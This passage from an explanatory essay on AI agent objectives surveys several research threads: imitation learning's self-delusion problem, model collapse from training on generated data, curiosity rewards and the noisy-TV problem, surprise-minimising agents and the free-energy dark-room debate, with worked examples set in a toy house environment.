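The frog at least resolves the question here, but with noisier feedback the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and played it on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. If an agent copying this expert plays machine 3 and loses, the loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the agent also counts its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies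 those odds by 0.6/0.1, or six, so they double after a loss. In two of the three runs shown, the agent settled on a wrong machine. When it ignored its own choices and learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three.

In language models, the same mistake may contribute to invented facts. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually know it, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues as if this were established.

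More recordings won't solve this, because the expert has the extra knowledge in all of them. The effect is small when the agent can see most of what the expert saw. Otherwise, the agent has to learn what happens when it acts without that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent acts and the expert then shows what it would have done. Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own attempts to open a padlock with 15 switches, five of which had settings that only the expert knew. The gap between the model's predicted and actual chances of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining reduced its false confidence but didn't teach it the five unknown settings.

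Ortega builds a general theory of agents on the rule that an agent's own choices are not evidence. The ideal agent considers every computable explanation of its interactions, gives more weight to shorter ones, and updates those weights only on the world's responses. Its target is what the world would have produced in its place, such as the missing label after a series of labelled examples. Ortega proves that the agent's total expected divergence from this target is finite, so if the target is always a single definite action, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes.

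The proof requires that a random process decide whether the world shows the next action or the agent has to supply it, and that the agent can't tell in advance which will happen. No actual program can implement this agent, though bounded versions are possible. As Ortega points out, the result doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent that perfectly continues a harmful pattern would satisfy it.

### Does predicting people take more than being like them?

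Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human text can still become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the entry "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. To predict the number after 8,633, a model must factor it, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, predicting which typing error a person will make requires a detailed model of how they type, though the person makes the error without effort.

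The training objective therefore keeps rewarding better prediction after the model has matched the people it predicts. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the task is harder than being a human drew more objections. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that human brains also predict sensory signals, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Comparing the two tasks means little without specifying how well each must be done. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that people are predictors in the same sense as language models.

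A related reply is that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of what training will produce. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors showed you each move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet a trained player would probably win only a third of the time. Language models may similarly improve their predictions mostly by learning the steps of human reasoning, rather than by finding superhuman ways to anticipate the result. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the objective doesn't limit models to human level, but how far a given model exceeds that level has to be measured.

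A model that predicts text well can also write poor long answers. Another commenter in the same discussion describes an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each word a model writes can take it further from the human text it learned to continue. For example, a model writing chess commentary may say that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then continue as if it had been. This combines compounding error with the self-delusion described above. The usual reply is that models can correct themselves using tools or feedback, which bring in information from outside their own text.

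Better prediction doesn't change what the agent copies, either. An agent that predicted the people in the house perfectly and acted on its predictions would still visit the screen 10% of the time. Predicting a bad chess player may take great skill, but an agent that plays the predicted moves will play badly. The skill used for prediction could appear in behaviour if designers condition on success or add a task reward, or if predictions start to influence what they predict, as a later section discusses.

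### When the data come from a model

So far the recordings have come from people, but as models write more of the text on the web, later models increasingly train on model-written text. Ortega and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its biases. Even an unbiased model can lose information this way.

Suppose the cloned agent in the house makes 20 visits, a new agent trains only on those 20 records, and this process repeats. There is a 12% chance that the first 20 visits don't include the screen. If so, no later agent will ever go there. The chance that two visits by the same agent go to different places starts at 0.46, and after $k$ rounds it is on average

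$$0.46 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^k$$

The variety of visits halves in about 14 rounds. Eventually all visits go to one place, with a 70% chance that it is the kitchen, 20% the workbench and 10% the screen. The training doesn't favour one habit over many, but each round loses some variety by chance and nothing restores it.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found that language models get worse when each generation is trained on text from the previous one. They call this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output later narrows until it has little in common with the original data. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

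In the house example, even a small share of real data preserves variety. If each of the 20 records has a 10% chance of being a new recording of a person, the chance that two visits differ settles at about 0.36 instead of falling to zero, because people keep reintroducing places that the agents have dropped. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves that, in a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. The paper also reports no collapse when developers do this in experiments with language and image models.

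Training a model on its own output is not always harmful. The agents that learned noughts and crosses also retrained on games they had played themselves, and they got better. The rules determined the result of each game, whereas the records in the house contain only the agents' own choices.

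## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for being surprised?

An imitator is limited to situations that somebody recorded. A curious agent collects its own data, because it earns a reward for reaching situations that it can't yet predict or hasn't seen before. Designers can train on this reward alone, or add it to a task reward that the agent would otherwise almost never find:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{curiosity}}$$

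The number $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) discusses Schmidhuber's first design, which rewarded the controller for the world model's errors. He had expected these errors to shrink as the world model learned a situation, so that the controller would earn less reward there and move on. But errors don't shrink where the environment is random, so the controller would stay there even though the world model had nothing more to learn. Schmidhuber therefore added a network that estimates how reliable the world model is in each situation, and rewarded the controller for changes in that estimate. In a test world with 100 states, some of them random, the world model's error on the predictable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

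Later versions share a training loop. After each action, the system calculates the curiosity reward from the new observation. PPO or a similar algorithm trains the policy on that reward, while the prediction networks train on the observations. Training the prediction networks usually lowers the reward for seeing the same thing again, so the policy's reward function keeps changing.

### Four curiosity rewards

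Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult and often pointless. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze, which would hold an agent's interest for ever without affecting it. Their system first encodes each observation $o$ as a shorter list of numbers, $\phi(o)$. One network looks at the encodings before and after an action and guesses what the action was. Training on this guess, known as inverse dynamics, makes the encoder keep whatever the agent's actions change and gives it no reason to keep the rest. Another network predicts the next encoding, and its error is the reward:

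$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The hat marks the prediction, and $\eta$ sets the scale. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width, squared error differs from surprise only by a constant and a scale factor.

Random network distillation doesn't predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a network $f$ random weights and never train it. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent has met, and the reward is

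$$r_t = \big\|\hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Although the output of $f$ is meaningless, the error in predicting it is a useful measure of novelty because it tends to be large for observations unlike those $\hat f$ has trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a rare digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

A third approach uses several world models. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and rewarded the agent for going where their predictions $f_k$ differed most from the average prediction $\bar f$:

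$$r_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \big\| f_k(o_t, a_t) - \bar f(o_t, a_t)\big\|^2$$

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses disagreement to approximate expected information gain. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs about its environment after an observation from its beliefs before it.

The disagreement formula doesn't contain the next observation, so disagreement is a self-checked signal by the definitions used here. The world models still train on real observations, though, so their predictions normally converge only where they have enough data. Leaving out the next observation also lets an agent calculate disagreement before acting. Pathak and colleagues used this property to adjust a robot arm's policy directly, without reinforcement learning. After 700 interactions, 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had not trained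 on, compared with 17% for random actions.

Learning progress, Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, took longer to work with camera images. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current world model's squared error and $g$ is a network that estimates what this would have been before the latest round of training. If the squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. If it stays at 0.08, the reward is zero, however large the error.

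The agent has to compare errors from similar situations. If it compared each error with the one at the previous step, it could walk from the screen to the cupboard and record 3 bits of progress without learning anything. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes a refinement that avoids this by grouping similar situations. In *Tracking Emotions* (Schillaci, Ciria and Lara, 2020), a simulated robot keeps a separate record of errors for each goal it pursues and chooses goals by the trend in those errors. The learning algorithm matters too. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, by Linke, Ady and colleagues, compared 14 intrinsic rewards and found that simple measures of the amount of learning worked well if each predictor slowed its own learning when it could make no progress. A predictor that never slows down keeps adjusting to noise, and these measures count the adjustments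 as learning.

### The house and the noisy television

Suppose the agent in the house is rewarded only for its raw surprise. Ten visits to the kitchen earn 10 bits, and ten visits to the screen earn 30. Nine visits to the screen and one to the workbench also earn 30, so the agent has no reason to look at the workbench, the one thing it could learn.

This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent sits for ever in front of a television showing random static. The other rewards behave differently in the house:

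| Reward | At the screen | At the workbench | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw surprise | 3 bits on every visit | 3 bits, once | Stays at the screen |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | None | None | No preference |
| Error on a random network | Until it has seen all eight pictures | Once | No preference |
| Disagreement or information gain | None | Once (3 bits of information) | No preference |
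| Learning progress | None | Once, after learning the picture | No preference |

Inverse-dynamics features keep the agent from being drawn to the screen because the encoder only has to identify which place the agent went to, not which picture was showing. For the same reason, they leave out the picture on the workbench. Random network distillation rewards any unfamiliar view. If one look is enough to learn a view, the agent needs about 22 visits on average to see all eight pictures on the screen, after which the screen gives no more reward than the cupboard. A screen that never repeated a picture could keep attracting the agent for much longer.

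An agent rewarded for disagreement between its models avoids getting stuck on randomness for a different reason. Suppose several models predict a coin flip, scored as 0 or 1. With enough data they all predict 0.5, so each still has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, but they no longer disagree. If each model trains on its own random resample of 100 flips, the variance between their predictions is about 0.0025.

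None of these rewards leads the agent to the kitchen, except by accident. Adding the task reward helps. With raw surprise, a kitchen visit is then worth $1 + \beta$ and a screen visit $3\beta$, so the agent settles in the kitchen only if $\beta$ is below one half. With information gain, an agent with a large $\beta$ goes to the workbench once and then to the kitchen every time.

Without a task reward, an agent trained on curiosity can lose its skills once it finds little surprising. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues used curiosity to train an agent to play the first level of Super Mario Bros. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. After more curiosity training on that level, the average fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

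*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) compares staring at static, which is completely unpredictable, with sitting in the dark, which is completely predictable. Both are boring to an agent rewarded for improving its predictions. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise, the subject of the next section, would choose the dark.

### Testing agents with real noise

Pathak and colleagues built one of several versions of the noisy television by replacing 40% of the image with white noise in a maze based on the game Doom. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still reached the goal every time, while one that predicted pixels struggled.

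That noise did not depend on the agent's actions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested noise that the agent could trigger. They used a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents trained on this reward alone never reached that room, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the maze also had a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning became drastically slower, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Inverse-dynamics features no longer protected the agent from the noise, probably because the encoder now had to represent the picture to tell whether the agent had changed the channel. In a similar test, a bonus based on disagreement did about as well as one based on prediction error when there was no television, and better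 when there was one.

Hou and colleagues ran a broader comparison. In one test, a car had to explore a valley, and one extra action replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited:

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
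| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The models stop disagreeing about a source of noise only after they have seen enough of it, and until then the agent wastes visits there. Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but without noise that method did much worse than disagreement. With five runs each, the difference between the two under noise is smaller than the variation between runs. In a three-dimensional maze with a wall of static, learning progress did best, reaching 1,434 of 2,176 places. Without the static, a method that rewards distance from places already visited did slightly better than learning progress.

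Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is at least a constant multiple of information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound doesn't support their description of the reward as rising and falling with information gain, since a high reward could still accompany a small gain.

### Playing without the score

Burda and colleagues' large-scale study is best known for what curiosity-driven agents achieved in environments without a television. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, two mazes and a two-player version of Pong. In the main tests, the agents never received the score. They also didn't receive the usual signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, rewarding an agent with 1 for every step it survives is enough to produce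 a high score.

The curious agent outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when it used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. Acting at random is a low standard, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Mario, an agent training on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The 2017 agent had got through just over 30% of the first level. It could not pass a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, so it never encountered anything beyond the pit.

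In two-player Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles. Neither was rewarded for winning, and their rallies grew until they lasted so long that the game emulator malfunctioned, cycling through background colours and ignoring the controls. Against the built-in opponent, games also kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, which suggests that the agent had learned to keep the ball bouncing.

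### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground temple. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so random play rarely finds them. The first level has 24 rooms. In Burda and colleagues' work on random network distillation, agents that never received the score consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. When the researchers added the score, the best agent often found 22, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level.

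| Training reward | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Score plus error on a random network | 8,152 |
| Score alone | 2,497 |
| Score plus error in predicting the next observation | 400 |

The average human scores 4,753. The score of 400 is an example of the noisy-TV problem. To make the game less predictable, the researchers had it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't know whether its next step would take it into the next room. Agents rewarded for failing to predict the next observation learned to go back and forth between two rooms.

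By contrast, once the random-network agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. A recording of one game shows the curiosity reward rising sharply at narrow escapes, but also at several of the agent's deaths. The agent got no reward for danger itself, but rare events and dangerous ones overlap in this game.

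The method also has limits that more training may not fix. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the agent must open two doors near the end to finish. To save enough keys, it has to leave two easier doors closed, giving up immediate points and new rooms. Burda and colleagues found that it did this only by chance. Results in other games varied. The bonus raised the average score in Venture from 0 to 1,859 but made little difference in Solaris, and in Pitfall! the agent found no points.

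*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses of random network distillation. The random network needs suitable starting weights, and the reward fades as the trained network becomes good at predicting the random network's output in general. Guo and colleagues' system, which predicts encodings of future observations, outperformed both random network distillation and the 2017 method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

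### Are games built for curious players?

A reward with no information about the score can still produce high scores. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues explain that people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. Progress brings new levels and enemies, while death sends the player back to a beginning they have seen many times. In Breakout, each brick the agent hits makes the pattern more complicated, and losing the last life restores the original wall. A curious agent therefore avoids dying because it can already predict the start of the game and gets little reward there.

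If this is right, curiosity should fail in games where seeking novelty doesn't earn points. This happened in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where the curious agent did no better than random play, and sometimes worse. Pong also fits, since a long rally is more varied than a quick win. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained without the score collected keys as long as they led to new rooms, but its score was not consistently high because it had no reason to repeat what it had already done. The television in the maze tests the same idea by adding novelty unrelated to progress.

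Curiosity may indirectly reward survival, which earns points in many games. This simpler explanation may account for much of the result in Breakout, but it doesn't explain why agents found secret rooms in Mario, or why they played with skulls when they could have stood somewhere safe. An experiment on Montezuma's Revenge also counts against it. Agents trained without the game's score found fewer rooms when death ended all future curiosity reward, which makes survival more valuable, than when they could keep collecting that reward in the next game.

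The evidence therefore supports the explanation from game design, but most of it comes from comparing games that differ in many ways. A more direct test would change one game so that each death led somewhere new. If the explanation is right, curious agents would die on purpose in that game. They would also rarely succeed in places that nobody arranged for an explorer, like the house, where the useful room is less interesting than the screen.

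### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models trained on automatically checked answers tend to settle on a few ways of solving a problem and stop exploring others, so several methods published in 2025 add a bonus for variety.

*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing answers to which it gave a low probability. The bonus $B$ is the average surprise per token of the model's own answer, and the total reward is

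$$\tilde r = r + \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. The cap, set by $\kappa$, is there because unlikely text is easy to produce and often bad. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and $\kappa$ is 2, an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.5 and an unusual wrong answer still earns nothing. Without a cap, random text would be the language model's television, one that it could switch on whenever it liked.

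Other methods measure how much an answer differs from earlier ones. The traditional way to reward novelty is to count visits, for example with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, but a language model almost never writes the same long text twice. *Count Counts* (2025) therefore uses a network to estimate counts. It ignores irrelevant material, such as computer code in a mathematics answer when the model can't run it, and discards isolated spikes in novelty, even large ones, in favour of longer stretches of unfamiliar reasoning. It then scales down the remaining bonus so that it can't outweigh the reward for correct answers. The 2017 and 2018 curiosity methods require training extra networks, which adds complexity with large models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids this by calculating the bonus from the model's hidden states, the numbers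 inside the network as it processes text. Answers get a larger bonus if their hidden states differ from those already covered.

These bonuses don't compare a prediction with anything outside the model, so they are all open to Amayuelas and colleagues' objection that sampling unusual text is not curiosity. They are useful mainly because a separate check decides which of the unusual answers are right. CoVo, the method introduced in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), has no such check. It adds a curiosity bonus because there is nothing to compare for consistency once the model's answers have all become alike. The bonus gives the model more answers to choose between, but the choice still depends on the model's own consistency.

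## What does an agent do when it is trained to avoid surprise?

A curious agent is rewarded for going where it predicts badly. Reversing the sign of that reward trains the agent to seek situations where little unexpected happens. Berseth and colleagues used this approach, which they call SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), to train agents in video games and robot simulations with no task reward.

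The agent starts each episode with no record of past states. Its reward after each action is the log-probability of the new state, judged by the episode so far:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$$

The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits the model, whose parameters are $\theta_t$. The model can be simple. For instance, it can treat each number describing the state as independent of the others.

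The policy also takes $\theta_t$ and the number of steps so far as input. It can therefore learn to accept some surprise now if the resulting record makes later states familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but the inside of the shelter then looks the same every day.

In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying, matching an agent trained on a penalty for each death. Keeping the board nearly empty avoids surprise because nearly empty boards look much more alike than badly stacked ones. Agents trained on two of the curiosity rewards from the previous section built more varied piles of blocks as training went on, and their scores fell. In two scenarios based on Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated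 humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge, whereas those trained on curiosity rewards jumped off.

Avoiding surprise sometimes required an added incentive to explore. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed between episodes. When trained on SMiRL's reward alone, it didn't explore enough to find the room. When it also received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

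### Why the surroundings matter

Tetris pieces keep falling whatever the player does, so an agent that does nothing still meets new states. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable. To measure instability, they compared the entropy (variety) of the states visited by agents that acted at random, sought novelty or avoided surprise.

| Environment | Novelty-seeking minus random | Surprise-avoiding minus random | Sum |
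|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces almost as much variety as novelty-seeking, so an agent needs skill only to produce order. In Berzerk, random play is nearly as repetitive as deliberate surprise avoidance, so the agent needs skill to produce variety instead. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their surprise-avoiding method to do badly in most Atari games.

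SMiRL's high scores partly reflect the choice of games, as they did for curiosity, because SMiRL does well in games where disorder kills the player. Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable environments, arguing that the real world resembles them because weather, accidents and other agents constantly disturb any order. That argument seems right for a robot outdoors, but it is less convincing for a program that can avoid most disturbances by leaving its messages unopened.

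The agent's behavior also depends on how the designer describes the state. If the description left out the fireballs, the agent would have no reason to dodge them unless being hit changed something else it could observe.

In the house, which is a stable environment, an agent that minimises surprise at the results of its actions spends all its time in the cupboard. Under SMiRL's reward, an agent that settled at the workbench would score as highly as one that settled in the cupboard. Neither reward gives the agent a reason to go to the kitchen.

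### Free energy

The cupboard example is a version of the dark-room problem, an objection to a theory of the brain rather than to any trained agent. That theory, the free-energy principle, is associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and holds that living things persist by avoiding states that are surprising for their kind. Active inference applies the principle to behaviour, and researchers use it to model animals and to build artificial agents.

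An agent often can't calculate its surprise directly, because what it observes depends on hidden facts and it would have to add up the probabilities over all of them. It can instead minimise variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. If $q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about the hidden facts $s$, and $p$ is its model of how they produce observations, then

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o)$$

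The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give it. The second is the surprise.

Suppose the agent starts out not knowing whether it is in the cupboard or the kitchen, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The cupboard is always dark, and the kitchen is dark in one of its two equally likely views. The agent sees darkness, which had a probability of 3/4, so its surprise is 0.42 bits. If it doesn't change its belief, its free energy is 0.50 bits. If it correctly raises the probability of the cupboard to 2/3, its free energy falls to 0.42 bits. No other belief would lower it further, so the agent would have to act and get a different observation.

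When the agent plans, the observations haven't arrived yet, so it compares actions by their expected free energy. One common way of writing this is

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log C(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,q(s \mid a)\big)\Big]$$

The agent chooses actions with low expected free energy, $G$. Its preferred distribution, $C$, gives a probability to each possible observation. The first term of $G$ is low when the agent is likely to see what it prefers. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which the previous section described as a curiosity reward. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) instead divide $G$ into risk, the divergence of predicted states from preferred ones, and ambiguity, the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in the predicted states.

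### Why not stay in the dark?

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, replies that an observation is surprising only relative to a model, and that the model includes the expectations a species has evolved about its own life. An animal whose model predicts a rich, stimulating environment would find a dark room surprising and leave. Darkness is unsurprising to animals that live in caves.

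On this account, an animal expects in some sense to be fed and active. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives as examples innate aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration, which the theory treats as prior beliefs about the states the animal will occupy. An animal that stays in the dark until it is starving has reached a state that was very unlikely under its model.

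Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this allows almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, one crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern fits its expectations about neighbouring pixels. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise. Clark, the philosopher, points out that somebody must then decide what the robot's job is and over what period to average its surprise.

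Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger alone doesn't explain why an agent that avoids surprise would leave a dark room, since growing hunger is easy to predict. Another explanation is that people predict they won't stay in dark rooms, but Sun and Firestone argue that this is either false or so flexible that it fits anything people might do. They compare it to the behaviourist claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. They also ask why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should look for water, when it could remove the prediction error by predicting that it won't drink.

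Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents hold some predictions with more confidence than others. An animal confidently predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, so it acts to change the world instead of revising the prediction. In a hunger striker, expectations that come from a cause temporarily outweigh those from the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that this leaves no essential difference between goals and predictions. They argue that the theory is still testable, because once researchers specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does should follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

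In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that such optimistic predictions reintroduce desires under another name, because whether a prediction counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An ascetic and a party-goer, for example, would make different optimistic predictions about their evenings. They add that people often predict things they then try to prevent. Someone who expects to drink too much may bring less cash, whereas an agent that always makes its predictions come true would drink more.

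The formula for $G$ can account for the drinker because it uses two distributions. One forecasts what will happen after each action, and the other, $C$, represents the outcomes the agent is set up to bring about. The forecast can include a drunken evening without $C$ including it. But this separation supports Sun and Firestone's main point, since the two distributions look very much like a belief and a desire.

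### Does information get the agent out?

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give another reply, which doesn't rely on optimism. They argue that an agent which minimises surprise over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, and will leave the dark room because the surprise it meets now lets it predict better later. The information term in expected free energy expresses this. Sun and Firestone respond that Seth and colleagues never say how long the period is. They add that people reread favourite poems and dying people take a last trip, though neither is likely to improve their later predictions.

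In the house, the agent leaves the cupboard for information only once, to look at the workbench. If it also avoids surprise, it then goes back to the cupboard or stays where it is.

Agents without an information term can end up in something close to a dark room. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, trained an agent in a grid with three zones that differed only in how noisy its observations were. There was no task reward. A world model learned to predict the next observation, and the policy's cost was the error in predicting the result of the action it had taken, with a small extra term to keep its choices varied. In the first 20 of 200 episodes, the agents roamed through all three zones. In the last 20, they spent almost all their time in the quietest one. (The policy formula as printed has the opposite sign and would favour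 errors, but the text calls the error a cost, and the behaviour fits that.)

Pae was studying a slowly changing internal state, not the dark-room problem, and needed a stable preference for one zone as a starting point. In a 30-run follow-up, *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference* (2026), Pae notes that the policy doesn't minimise expected free energy. The result is therefore evidence about penalising prediction error, not about active inference as a whole.

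### A reward rewritten as an expectation

The dispute over whether preferences are really predictions has an exact mathematical counterpart. Da Costa and colleagues take a reward function $R$ and define the preferred distribution as

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\lambda R(o)}}{Z}$$

Here, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding observations, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\lambda R(o)}$ over all observations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Da Costa and colleagues define $C$ over states, but the calculation is the same.) Taking logarithms gives

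$$\log C(o) = \lambda R(o) - \log Z$$

Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on what the agent does, minimising the expected value of $-\log C(o)$ is the same as maximising expected reward. The designers still supply the goal, but as a prior probability instead of a score.

The house has 19 possible views if all the pictures are different: one in the cupboard, eight on the screen, eight that might be on the workbench and two in the kitchen. The two kitchen views together have a preferred probability of 24% with $\lambda = 1$ and 95% with $\lambda = 5$. For the agent with $\lambda = 5$, the cupboard view is 7.2 bits more surprising relative to $C$ than a kitchen view. The agent still predicts the cupboard view perfectly, but $C$ gives that view a low probability.

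This makes Friston's reply to the dark-room problem work for an artificial agent, but it requires somebody to give the kitchen a high probability so that the cupboard becomes surprising. Evolution may have done that for animals, but a robot's designers have to do it themselves, and they face the same difficulty as designers who write a reward. If the workbench picture is a photograph of the kitchen and $C$ gives both views the same high probability, this agent will settle for the photograph too.

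Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. *Active inference* (2019) compared three agents on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. When the experimenters derived the preferences from the reward function, the active inference agent behaved almost exactly like a reinforcement learning agent that also tracked its uncertainty. When they specified only what to avoid, both of these agents and the third, a simpler learner, went round in circles.

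### What remains different

The main remaining difference is that information has a value even if the designers never reward it. With natural logarithms, the 3 bits at the workbench are worth 2.08, and a kitchen visit is worth $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent goes to the workbench once and then always to the kitchen. With $\lambda = 3$, it goes straight to the kitchen and never looks at the workbench. Dividing everything by $\lambda$ shows that this is the same as adding a curiosity bonus with weight $1/\lambda$ to the task reward. Active inference explains why the bonus should be there, but the designers still set its weight when they choose how strong the preferences are.

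They also determine what counts as information. The calculation above assumes that the agent's model treats the pictures on the screen as noise. If the model treated each picture as a hidden fact, the agent would gain 3 bits from each look at the screen and 1 bit from each view of the kitchen. With $\lambda = 1$, the screen would then be worth 2.08 and the kitchen 1.69, so the agent would stay in front of the noisy television.

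Da Costa and colleagues proved that, as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the standard version of active inference maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further. It scores a first action by adding up all the plans that begin with it, including plans that the agent would abandon once it saw what happened. The imitator in the card game undervalued the diamond for a similar reason. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, and maximises reward over any fixed number of steps. Among equally rewarding actions, it picks those that keep the widest range of future states open.

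### Agents that choose their own preferences

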